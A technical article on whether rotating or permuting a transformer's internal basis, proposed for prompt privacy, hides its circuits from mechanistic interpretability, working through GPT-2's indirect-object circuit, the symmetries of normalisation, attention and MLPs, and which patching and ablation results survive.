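# Whether a change of basis hides a transformer's circuits

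## Circuits, coordinates and who is looking

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and uses a large set of fixed numbers called weights to turn those vectors into other vectors until it produces a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the vectors and weights what procedure a trained model follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the field's modern form to a 2020 research programme called "Circuits", which described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms.

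The numbers in a vector depend on a choice of axes, or basis. Anyone with a copy of a transformer can reorder those numbers or rotate the axes, then adjust the weights so that every internal vector looks different but the model gives the same answers. Engineers have proposed such tricks as a fast way to protect privacy, because a user who runs a language model on somebody else's computer may want to hide the prompt from the computer's owner, and proper cryptography makes the model much slower. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) asks whether the scrambling also defeats interpretability, or whether the same circuits remain in unfamiliar coordinates. A circuit might survive but be very hard to find, and finding it is a different task from recovering a user's prompt from the scrambled numbers.

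### How a transformer turns a prompt into a prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in where they split the text. One version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An embedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much interpretability research, the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each vector has 768 coordinates. The model looks up the vector for each token in the prompt and adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

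Each token then has a running vector, the residual stream. GPT-2 small passes it through twelve layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Each part reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier parts have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, an output matrix, often called the unembedding, multiplies the final vector to give one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

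Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. Each attention layer of GPT-2 small contains twelve heads, which run in parallel and add their results separately. Each head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O, which work in two pairs. The query-key pair determines which positions the head attends to. For a token at position i and another at position j, the head computes the score (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ), where x is the stream vector after normalisation, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. (The score formula omits a constant scale factor and biases. In models like GPT-2, j can only be i itself or an earlier position.) The value-output pair determines what the head copies. The head adds the sum of Aᵢⱼ·OVxⱼ over all permitted positions j to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two steps are separable, so one can freeze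 the attention weights and study the copying by itself.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 small), and passes each one through a fixed curve that flattens most negative values to nearly zero. A second matrix brings the result back to 768 coordinates. Because the curve acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron is a natural unit of the computation, but it is much less obvious that a single coordinate of the residual stream is one.

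The model also normalises the vector before each part reads the stream, to control the vector's size. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies by a learned scale. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates and later applies a separate learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Those extra steps depend on particular axes, so LayerNorm needs more care than RMSNorm when the basis changes.

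### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Given "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", a fluent reader continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the model has to pick the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyses how GPT-2 small does this task. It measures performance by the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

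Wang and colleagues were looking for a circuit, which they defined as a part of a model's computational graph that carries out a particular behaviour. The graph's nodes are components such as heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the paths by which one component feeds another. The paper notes that earlier work used a finer definition, in which the nodes are features (meaningful directions in the model's vector space). A change of basis affects the two definitions differently, because a direction has to be written in some basis, while a label such as "layer 9, head 6" contains no coordinates.

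The procedure they found is to note the names, drop any repeated name, and output the one left. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and add a signal to the stream that marks the repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final "to". They read the signal and alter the queries of later heads, the name movers, so that these attend less to "John". The name movers also act at "to", where they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output.

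Wang and colleagues tested both parts of the name-mover explanation. On the query-key side, the name movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. On the value-output side, they took the stream vector at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's value-output matrix and then by the output matrix, and checked which tokens scored highest. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

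The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. With every other head switched off at the relevant positions, it keeps 87% of the logit difference, which is a good result. But when the researchers switched off all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing little or none of this work took over. Wang and colleagues call these backup name movers. Two other heads consistently push against the correct answer, and the researchers could only guess why. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a mismatch between the circuit and the whole model, they found cases where the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. They also left the MLPs mostly unexamined. The known circuit is therefore a well-tested but partial description, and any comparison between a scrambled model and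 an ordinary one that relies on it has the same gaps.

### The tools

Activation patching replaces an activation (any intermediate vector) in one run with the corresponding activation from another. In the example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher pastes one vector from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, separate two uses of the method. Pasting from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour, and pasting the other way tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour.

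Wang and colleagues traced their circuit mainly with path patching, a variant that restricts the replacement to chosen routes between components. Patching one place at a time has a known weakness, because a head's measured effect might change when another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, checked this for the link from an S-inhibition head to a name mover. When they changed the S-inhibition head, the measured effect of the name mover usually moved very little: the median shift was 2.62% of that effect's normal size. This is reassuring for this circuit, although they call the result exploratory.

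Ablation removes a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over a set of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues preferred averages because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the output's usual value. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name.

Direct logit attribution relies on the final stream being a sum. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can multiply a single layer's or head's contribution by the output matrix on its own. For the names task, this means taking the dot product of a head's output with the difference between the output vectors for "Mary" and "John". The final normalisation complicates the split slightly, so researchers usually hold its scale fixed.

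The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to the whole stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. This assumes that the middle layers use the same basis as the last one, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states explicitly. The assumption fails even in some ordinary models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible readings on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes learning a separate correction for each layer.

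A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property, such as whether a word is plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) make this limitation central to their account of probing in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different difficulty, that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists an October 2023 project that extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 the method had been applied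 to models with billions of weights.

### What it means to change the basis

The vector (3, 4) has length 5. Swapping its coordinates gives (4, 3). Rotating the original vector by 45 degrees gives roughly (−0.71, 4.95), which contains neither original number but still has length 5. Doubling the original first coordinate and adding the second to it gives (10, 4), which has length about 10.8. None of these operations loses information, since anyone who knows the rule used can reverse it.

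These are small cases of the three kinds of map that matter for scrambling. A permutation only reorders coordinates. An orthogonal map, loosely called a rotation even when it includes a reflection, can mix coordinates but preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Permutations are a special case of orthogonal maps. A general invertible linear map can also stretch and shear, so it may change lengths and angles. It still preserves linear relations, so if one vector was the sum of two others, it still is.

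There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ permutations of 768 coordinates. An orthogonal map on them has 294,528 adjustable numbers, and a general invertible map has 589,824. Counts like these are poor evidence of secrecy. A cipher that swaps the letters of the alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers easily.

Anyone who applies a map to the residual stream must also change the weights to keep the model working. Every matrix that reads the stream must first undo the map, and everything that writes to the stream must apply it. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that, setting normalisation aside, one can rotate the stream in this way without changing the model's behaviour, and they concluded that the stream has no privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that without a privileged basis, there is no reason to expect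 an individual coordinate to mean anything in particular.

### Three observers

If somebody changes a model's basis and keeps the transformation secret, the meaning of "hidden" depends on what the person looking for the circuits has access to.

One observer holds the scrambled weights and can run and alter the model. This could be an outside auditor or a company that hosts the model for a client. Unless the owner has also relabelled the tokens, this observer can type in the sentence about John and Mary, record every internal vector, switch heads off, paste activations from one run into another, and train new probes and SAEs on the resulting activations. The observer lacks only the original set of axes. A circuit would be hidden from this observer if they could not locate or explain it even with all this access.

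Another observer sees scrambled activations from other people's prompts and has the public, unscrambled version of the same model. This observer cannot interfere with the runs, but can feed any text to the public model and compare its activations with the scrambled ones. Against this observer, a scheme mainly needs to hide the prompts. It succeeds if the observer cannot match the scrambled activations to the text that produced them, however much the observer knows about how the public model works.

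A third observer sees only scrambled activations. Someone who intercepts traffic between two machines running a private model would be in roughly this position, with no weights to run, no original to compare against and no text whose vectors are known. "Hidden" could mean that this person recovers no words. It could also have a much stricter meaning, for example that the person cannot tell whether two prompts were the same.

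A real party can have several kinds of access at once. Florencio and Barton consider an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the model as agreed but tries to learn what it can from the data passing through. If the model is a scrambled copy of a public one, such a server may hold the scrambled weights, see the users' activations and be able to download the original. A scheme that would stop an eavesdropper who has only the activations still has to be checked against that server.

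## Which scramblings leave the model's function unchanged

A scrambled model is only useful if it still gives the right answers. Here, it must produce the same output as the original for every possible prompt, apart from tiny rounding errors. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call a change of weights with this property a functional symmetry. They distinguish it from weaker symmetries, which preserve only the training loss or only the outputs on some of the data.

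Some parts of a transformer can be scrambled with any full-rank (that is, invertible) matrix, because its inverse can go into the next set of weights. People often say this is true of the whole model, but it is false in other parts. The residual stream of a standard model can be rotated but not stretched. An attention head often allows any invertible map inside it, while the neurons of an MLP can be reordered but not mixed.

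### Rotating the residual stream

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues proved the main result in *SliceGPT* (2024), while looking for a way to shrink language models. They write the stream for a whole prompt as a table X, with one row for each token and one column for each coordinate. From here on, vectors are rows, a matrix W turns the row x into xW, and Q stands for an orthogonal matrix, not a head's query matrix. Orthogonal means that QQᵀ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that changes nothing, so Qᵀ undoes Q.

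If a transformer uses RMSNorm without learned scales, the following replacements provably leave its output unchanged for any orthogonal matrix Q of the right size.

| Weights | What they do | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings, E | write the first stream vector | EQ |
| Query, key, value and first MLP matrices, Wᵢₙ | read the stream | QᵀWᵢₙ |
| Biases added after reading | act inside a layer | no change |
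| Attention output and second MLP matrices, Wₒᵤₜ | write to the stream | WₒᵤₜQ |
| Biases added after writing, b | write to the stream | bQ |
| Output matrix, U | reads the final stream | QᵀU |

The proof uses the fact that normalising and rotating can happen in either order: RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q. This holds because RMSNorm divides a vector by a number that depends only on its length, and xQ has the same squared length as x, since xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, check that it still holds with the small constant that real implementations include to avoid dividing by zero.

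1. Where the original model starts with the vector x for some token, the new model starts with xQ.
2. A layer normalises its copy of the stream and multiplies it by a reading matrix. In the new model this gives RMSNorm(xQ)QᵀWᵢₙ = RMSNorm(x)QQᵀWᵢₙ = RMSNorm(x)Wᵢₙ, which is the original result.
3. The nonlinear steps (the softmax in attention, the curve in the MLP) therefore receive the same numbers as before and return the same numbers. Call them h.
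4. The original layer adds z = hWₒᵤₜ + b to the stream. The new one adds hWₒᵤₜQ + bQ, which is zQ.
5. The new stream is xQ + zQ = (x + z)Q, a rotated copy of the original stream after the same layer. The argument then repeats from step 2 for every later layer.
6. At the end, RMSNorm(xQ)QᵀU = RMSNorm(x)U, so the logits are the same.

In step 3, the rotation cancels before a layer's nonlinear computation, so anyone looking for circuits will find every attention weight and neuron at exactly the same value as before. Only the stream and what the layers write to it look different.

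Ashkboos and colleagues stated their version of the theorem for a model that normalises the stream itself after each addition. GPT-2 and most current models normalise only the copy that each layer reads, as in the steps above. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training method that updates weights in rotated coordinates, states the theorem for this second design.

Both versions need the same Q in every layer. If the stream x were rotated by Q₁ and a layer's output z by Q₂, their sum xQ₁ + zQ₂ would not be a rotated copy of x + z. Gong and colleagues tested rotations on a small, untrained transformer with about a million weights. One shared rotation caused essentially no change in the predicted next-token probabilities, whereas a separate random rotation for each matrix changed them significantly. They also tried general invertible matrices, but used a different one for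 each weight matrix, so we can't tell from that test whether a single shared stretch would work.

A transformer can use a different rotation at each depth if a matrix is added to the skip connection, which carries the old stream past a layer. To get from the rotation Q₁ to Q₂, the model multiplies the old stream by Q₁ᵀQ₂ before adding the new output. Ashkboos and colleagues did this because the best rotation for compression varied with depth. The extra matrices require more computation and add little secrecy against an observer who has the weights. That observer can read the matrices from the weights, multiply them together, and bring every layer back to the basis of the first one. Only one rotation then remains unknown, as when every layer uses the same rotation.

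Two models that compute exactly the same function can still be very different to work on. In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream so that they could delete coordinates afterwards. They chose Q so that most of the stream's variation fell into some of the coordinates, then removed the others. When they pruned the smallest columns or rows without rotating first, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. With the rotation, cutting the stream of Llama-2 70B by a quarter raised perplexity only from 3.32 to 4.60.

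### A small example, and why stretching fails

A stream with two coordinates is enough to check the theorem by hand. Let x = (3, 4), and suppose the model normalises by dividing by the vector's length, which is 5. (RMSNorm differs from this only by a constant factor.) A readout w = (1, 2) then gives (3·1 + 4·2)/5 = 11/5.

Now let Q be the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The stream becomes

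xQ = (3·0.6 − 4·0.8, 3·0.8 + 4·0.6) = (−1.4, 4.8),

which still has length 5. The readout becomes Qᵀw = (−1, 2). The new model computes (1.4 + 9.6)/5 = 11/5, as before, although none of the numbers in the stream are the same.

Next, we stretch the first axis by 2. The stream becomes (6, 4), and we halve the readout's first entry to compensate, giving (0.5, 2). The sum is still 3 + 8 = 11, so without normalisation the output would not change. But normalisation divides by the stream's length, which is now about 7.21, so the model returns 11/7.21, or about 1.53, instead of 2.2.

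No fixed change to the weights can correct this error, because its size depends on the input. The stretched model returns 69% of the right answer for x = (3, 4) and 59% for x = (4, 3).

This argument extends to any number of coordinates. Suppose an invertible matrix A acts on the stream, and some matrix B, placed in front of every reading matrix, recovers the original normalised vector. Then (xA/|xA|)B = x/|x| for every x, so xAB = (|xA|/|x|)x, and AB turns every vector into a multiple of itself. A linear map can only do that if it multiplies all vectors by the same number c. Hence |xA| = c|x| for every x, and A is a rotation combined with a uniform change of scale. The normalisation removes the change of scale if its small constant is adjusted to match, but changing the scale hides very little.

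A general invertible map A can still leave the function unchanged if the normalisation step changes too. In the example, the model would have to halve the first coordinate of (6, 4) before computing the length, which would again be 5. In general, it would divide the scrambled vector y by |yA⁻¹| instead of |y|. This requires storing A⁻¹, or at least the product A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ, which determines A up to a rotation. An observer with the weights could therefore undo all the stretching and shearing, leaving only an unknown rotation, as before.

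The usual statement that any full-rank change of basis leaves the model's function unchanged is therefore correct for a simplified transformer without normalisation, the setting in which Elhage and colleagues discussed changes of basis. For the residual stream of a standard model, the change of basis must be orthogonal.

### LayerNorm and learned gains

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, which removes only the component along the all-ones direction, where every coordinate is equal. In the original model, subtracting the average from (5, 5) leaves (0, 0). In a model rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (0, 7.07), and subtracting the average leaves (−3.54, 3.54).

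*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) finds that LayerNorm is compatible with every rotation that leaves the all-ones vector unchanged. For GPT-2 small, such a rotation has 293,761 free parameters, only 767 fewer than an unrestricted one. Even so, a randomly chosen rotation will almost certainly change the all-ones vector.

Ashkboos and colleagues remove the restriction by converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm before they rotate anything. Subtracting the average is a linear operation, so they write it as a matrix M and multiply everything that writes to the stream by it: E becomes EM, Wₒᵤₜ becomes WₒᵤₜM, and b becomes bM. Every vector added to the stream then has an average of zero, and so does their sum. The layers still receive the same inputs, because LayerNorm would have subtracted the average anyway. The only normalisation step left is dividing by the standard deviation,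 which equals the root mean square when the average is zero, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm.

That leaves LayerNorm's learned scales, or gains, and its offsets. Let G be the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let β be the vector of offsets. If u is the vector after normalisation, the layer computes

(uG + β)Wᵢₙ + bᵢₙ = u(GWᵢₙ) + (βWᵢₙ + bᵢₙ).

Folding moves the gains into the reading matrix and the offsets into the bias that follows it. After folding, the normalisation has no learned parameters and any orthogonal Q will work. RMSNorm models such as Llama also have gains, which need to be folded in the same way.

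GPT-2 as published uses the same matrix for its embeddings and, transposed, for its output. A rotation alone would preserve this, but folding makes the two matrices differ, so the model has to store both.

Conversion also leaves a small trace. Nothing in the converted model writes in the all-ones direction, so after scrambling, nothing writes in the rotated version of that direction. An observer who has the weights and knows that the original model used LayerNorm can find the one direction that no matrix writes in. This reveals where Q sends one known vector, up to sign. Determining Q completely would require knowing this for 768 vectors.

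Applying the replacements in the table without first folding the gains can change the model's output. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the gains are 2 and 1. The original output is (3·2·1 + 4·1·2)/5 = 2.8. With the rotated stream (−1.4, 4.8), the rotated readout (−1, 2) and the gains still in place, the output is (2.8 + 9.6)/5 = 2.48. If the gains are first folded into the readout, w becomes (2, 2), Qᵀw becomes (−0.4, 2.8), and the output is 2.8 again.

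Choosing new gains does not usually help. To match the rotated readout, the new gain matrix would have to be QᵀGQ. In the example, this matrix has off-diagonal entries of 0.48, so it mixes the two coordinates, while gains can only scale each coordinate separately. If all the gains are different, QᵀGQ is diagonal only when Q is a signed permutation, a matrix that reorders the coordinates and may flip some of their signs. The gains must then be reordered in the same way. Swapping the example's coordinates gives x = (4, 3) and w = (2, 1). The readout is still 2.8 if the gains are also swapped, to 1 and 2, but it changes to 3.8 if they are not.

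(When several coordinates have equal gains, Q may also rotate them among themselves, but every normalisation in the model has its own gains and Q must suit all of them.)

LayerNorm narrows the choice further, because flipping the signs of only some coordinates changes their average. Under the simple replacement rule, GPT-2 with its published normalisation therefore allows little more than permutations, with or without flipping every sign. All other rotations need the conversion first.

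Gong and colleagues describe the condition a little too loosely. They write that the theorem holds exactly for LayerNorm if its gains are all one, but this ignores the subtraction of the average. In their own experiment, when they replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm in the small untrained model, a shared rotation did change the predictions, though only very slightly. A slightly wrong implementation of a scrambling scheme may therefore look right on an untrained model, so trained models need to be tested separately.

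### Inside an attention head

The maps so far change the residual stream. Others change only the vectors inside one component. Nothing normalises these vectors in a GPT-2 head, so the usual statement about full-rank maps is true there.

A head in GPT-2 small turns each stream vector into a query q and a key k, each with 64 coordinates, and its attention score is qkᵀ. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix S, we can change the query matrix so that q becomes qS and the key matrix so that k becomes k(S⁻¹)ᵀ. The new score is qSS⁻¹kᵀ = qkᵀ, so the head attends to the same tokens even though its queries and keys may look completely different.

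The same kind of change of basis also preserves a head's copying, which depends only on the product of its value matrix V and output matrix O. Replacing V with VT and O with T⁻¹O, for any invertible T, leaves that product unchanged. Morrow (2026) proves both results in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* and shows that the query and key biases have to change along with their matrices.

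Some of the biases are redundant. A key bias adds the same amount to a query's score with every token, and adding a constant to all the inputs of a softmax doesn't change its output. Because the attention weights sum to one, a value bias adds a constant vector to the head's output, which the layer's output bias can absorb. As Morrow notes, training cannot determine these numbers separately, and someone who wants to scramble a model can change them without affecting its function. The heads can also appear in any order, because the layer adds up their results.

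van Nierop counts the continuous freedoms in GPT-2 small. There are 144 heads with two 64 × 64 matrices each, which gives 1,179,648 adjustable numbers. With the 293,761 for the residual stream, the total is 1,473,409, or about 1.3% of the model's weights. (The derivation omits the learned gains, so the residual-stream part of the count holds only after folding.)

A 2025 theorem shows that a single attention layer without rotary encoding (described below) has no other freedoms. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem. If two such layers compute the same function, reordering the heads of the first and applying one S and one T in each head turns it into the second. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product, which is true for almost all possible weights. The result still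 holds when position vectors are added to the input, as in GPT-2.

This theorem does not cover the rotation Q, because Q changes what a single layer computes. The rotated layer takes rotated inputs and returns rotated outputs, and only the function of the whole model stays the same. As far as Tran and colleagues know, nobody has found the complete list of scramblings that leave the function of a many-layer model unchanged, so there may be others besides those in this section.

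### Rotary encoding and shared keys

Most recent language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors to the stream. RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each plane. The score between a query and a key therefore depends on the distance between their tokens.

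With rotary position embeddings, the attention score is qRkᵀ, where R is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. Scrambling the queries and keys by an invertible matrix S changes the score to qSRS⁻¹kᵀ. S cancels only if SR = RS, and this must hold for the rotation at every distance.

In a single plane, S could double the first coordinate of a query and halve the second, while the key's first coordinate is halved and its second is doubled. Suppose the query is (1, 0), the key is (0, 1), and they are at a distance for which R is a quarter turn. In the original model, R turns the query into (0, 1), so the score is 1. In the scrambled model, the query is (2, 0), which R turns into (0, 2). The key is also (0, 2), so the score is 4.

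If S commutes with all these rotations, it cannot mix the planes, because they turn at different speeds. Within each plane, it can only rotate and scale uniformly, which leaves two adjustable numbers per plane. A head with 128 coordinates therefore has 128 adjustable numbers instead of 16,384. Morrow derives the same family in outline, and Tran and colleagues prove that no other maps are possible between queries and keys, again for almost all weights. Even most permutations are ruled out, because swapping two planes gives each one the wrong speed, and swapping the two coordinates within a plane reverses its direction of rotation.

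Rotary encoding isn't applied to values, so any invertible T still works for them. It also doesn't restrict rotations of the residual stream, because these cancel before the model computes any queries or keys.

Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Heads that share keys must also share S, because a shared key can undo only one map. The same is true of values and T. Llama-2 70B has 64 query heads in 8 groups, with 128 coordinates per head. Without accounting for the model's rotary encoding, Morrow calculates that grouping reduces the query-key freedom in each layer from 1,048,576 numbers to 131,072. When both grouping and rotary encoding are included, Morrow's general formula gives 8 × 128 = 1,024.

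Newer models therefore allow much less scrambling between queries and keys than GPT-2 does. A scheme designed for GPT-2 that applies arbitrary matrices between queries and keys would break a Llama model.

### MLP neurons can change places but cannot mix

An MLP applies the same activation function to every neuron, so the order of the neurons makes no difference. If we reorder the columns of the MLP's first matrix, the biases added after it, and the rows of the second matrix in the same way, each neuron gets a new index but receives the same input and has the same effect on the output.

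Rotating the neurons changes the model's function, as the matrix Q from the earlier example shows. The simplest curve is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two neurons have the inputs (1, −1). ReLU returns (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by Q, they become (1.4, 0.2), and ReLU leaves them unchanged because both are positive. Rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

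van Nierop considers all invertible maps of the hidden layer and concludes that the nonlinearity rules out everything except the identity, the map that changes nothing. This is too strong, since it overlooks reordering, which Zhao and colleagues trace back to work from 1990. The mistake does not affect van Nierop's count of redundant weights, which covers only freedoms that vary continuously. For scrambling, however, it matters a lot: each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and an owner can shuffle them freely.

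Some activation functions allow neurons to be rescaled as well as reordered. With ReLU, one can multiply everything that enters a neuron by any positive factor and divide what leaves it by the same factor, because scaling a number before ReLU gives the same result as scaling it afterward. This is not true of the smoother function GPT-2 uses. Many newer models have gated MLPs, where each neuron's value is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through the activation function. The other can be multiplied by any nonzero factor if the output matrix divides by it again. Any reordering has to apply to both numbers.

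It is harder to establish a complete list of symmetries for MLPs than for attention. According to Zhao and colleagues, mathematicians have shown that, under known conditions, the only symmetries of tanh networks are reordering neurons and flipping their signs. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries. For example, a ReLU neuron that never becomes active contributes nothing, so changing many of its weights has no effect. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, hidden symmetries were rarer in wide networks and more common in deep ones.

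Unlike stream coordinates, neurons keep their identity under any of these changes. Each one is still a single neuron somewhere in the same layer, with the same activity on every prompt, apart from a constant factor in the cases just described.

### Reordering features and reordering tokens

In the table X, each row is a token and each column is a coordinate. The permutations discussed above reorder the columns, so every token's coordinates end up in the same new order. The word "permutation" can also refer to reordering the rows, which changes the order of the tokens.

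Some parts of a transformer would work the same way if the rows were shuffled. Normalisation and the MLPs handle each row separately. Attention on its own also ignores order, which is why transformers need a position encoding, as Tran and colleagues note. If the position vectors are already in the stream when the rows are shuffled, an attention layer without a mask returns the same rows in the shuffled order, and the owner can restore the original order.

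Language models like GPT-2 have a mask that stops each token from attending to later ones. In "John gave Mary", "Mary" can attend to all three tokens. If we reverse the rows and leave the mask unchanged, "Mary" comes first and can attend only to itself, while "John" comes last and can attend to the two tokens that originally followed it. Every reordering of the rows gives at least one token access to a token that originally came after it, so no reordering preserves the function for all inputs.

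The owner could make the computation correct again by shuffling the mask in the same way as the rows, but the shuffled mask would reveal the original order. Whoever runs the model needs that mask and can count how many tokens each row may attend to. The row with one permitted token was originally first, the row with two was second, and so on.

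## Which interpretability measurements survive a change of basis

Rotating the residual stream changes nearly every number in it but doesn't change the model's outputs. If a tool that reads the stream returns the same result after the rotation, the result is invariant. If the result rotates with the stream, so that undoing the rotation recovers the original result, it is equivariant. Some results are neither, and measuring them in the original model gives little information about the rotated one.

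The replacements from the previous section determine which case applies. There, x becomes xQ, a matrix W that reads the stream becomes QᵀW, and a matrix W that writes to it becomes WQ. For GPT-2, "original" below means the version with RMSNorm and folded gains, because a general rotation works only on that version.

### Attention, patching and ablation

Attention weights are invariant because the rotation cancels before a head computes its queries and keys. One can also study a head from its weights alone. Call its query matrix F and its key matrix K, since Q already stands for the rotation. The score between stream vectors x and y is xFKᵀyᵀ, so the product FKᵀ determines where the head attends. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) calls this product a basis-independent observable because invertible changes of basis inside a head cancel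 in it. Rotating the stream, however, turns the product into QᵀFKᵀQ, which changes its entries but not its singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes).

In the two-coordinate example, which omits normalisation to keep the sums short, patching has the same effect in the original and rotated models. In the original model, the stream is x = (3, 4) and the readout w = (1, 2) gives 11. In the rotated model, the stream is (−1.4, 4.8) and the readout is (−1, 2), which also gives 11. Suppose a second prompt produces (5, 0) at the same place in the original model. Replacing x with that vector gives 5, a change of −6. In the rotated model, the second prompt produces (5, 0)Q = (3, 4), which matches the original x only by coincidence. Patching it in gives −3 + 8 = 5, again a change of −6.

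This works for any whole-vector patch, because the later layers of the rotated model treat x′Q exactly as the original layers treat x′. The patch has to come from the rotated model's own run. Pasting in the unrotated (5, 0) would give −5, a change of −16, mostly because the bases don't match.

Path patching replaces one component's contribution z with z′ in the input to chosen receivers. In the rotated model, those receivers get (x − z + z′)Q, and their reading matrices undo Q as usual. Setting a head's output to zero has the same effect in both models because 0Q = 0. So does replacing the output with its average over reference prompts, since the average of the rotated vectors is the rotated average. Direct logit attribution gives the same scores because zQ·QᵀU = zU and the final normalisation divides by the same number as before.

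A researcher who repeated the work of Wang and colleagues on a rotated GPT-2 small would find the same circuit and get the same numbers they published, apart from rounding. The researcher would not need to know the rotation Q, or even that the model was rotated.

### Single coordinates

Now suppose we patch only the first coordinate. In the original model, (3, 4) becomes (5, 4) and the readout rises from 11 to 13, a change of +2. In the rotated model, (−1.4, 4.8) becomes (3, 4.8) and the readout falls from 11 to 6.6, a change of −4.4. Patching only the second coordinate changes the readout by −8 in the original basis and by −1.6 in the rotated one. The two changes add up to −6 in both bases, but the rotation changes how that total is divided between the coordinates. Ablation results also depend on the basis. Setting the first coordinate to zero changes the readout by −3 in the original basis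 and by −1.4 in the rotated one.

The original one-coordinate patch has an equivalent in the rotated model, where the original first axis points along (0.6, 0.8). Moving the stream by 2 in that direction gives (−0.2, 6.4) and a readout of 13, the same as in the original model. Patching a direction is therefore equivariant, and a researcher could search for the right direction instead of assuming that it lies along an axis.

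A permutation does much less damage because it only moves each coordinate to a new index. The coordinate keeps its value and effect, so the researcher only has to find it again.

Lists of outlier dimensions don't survive a rotation. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, note that a few coordinates of transformer activations have far more variance than the rest. Suppose one of 768 coordinates is 100 and the others are close to zero. After a random rotation, a typical coordinate has a size of about 100/√768, or 3.6, and none stands out. The large component still has length 100, but it no longer lies along an axis.

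A method's dependence on coordinates can be harder to spot when the method never refers to a specific coordinate. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) examines parallel analysis, which estimates how many principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) of a table of activations reflect real structure. The method shuffles the values within each column separately to destroy the correlations between coordinates. It then keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled tables usually give.

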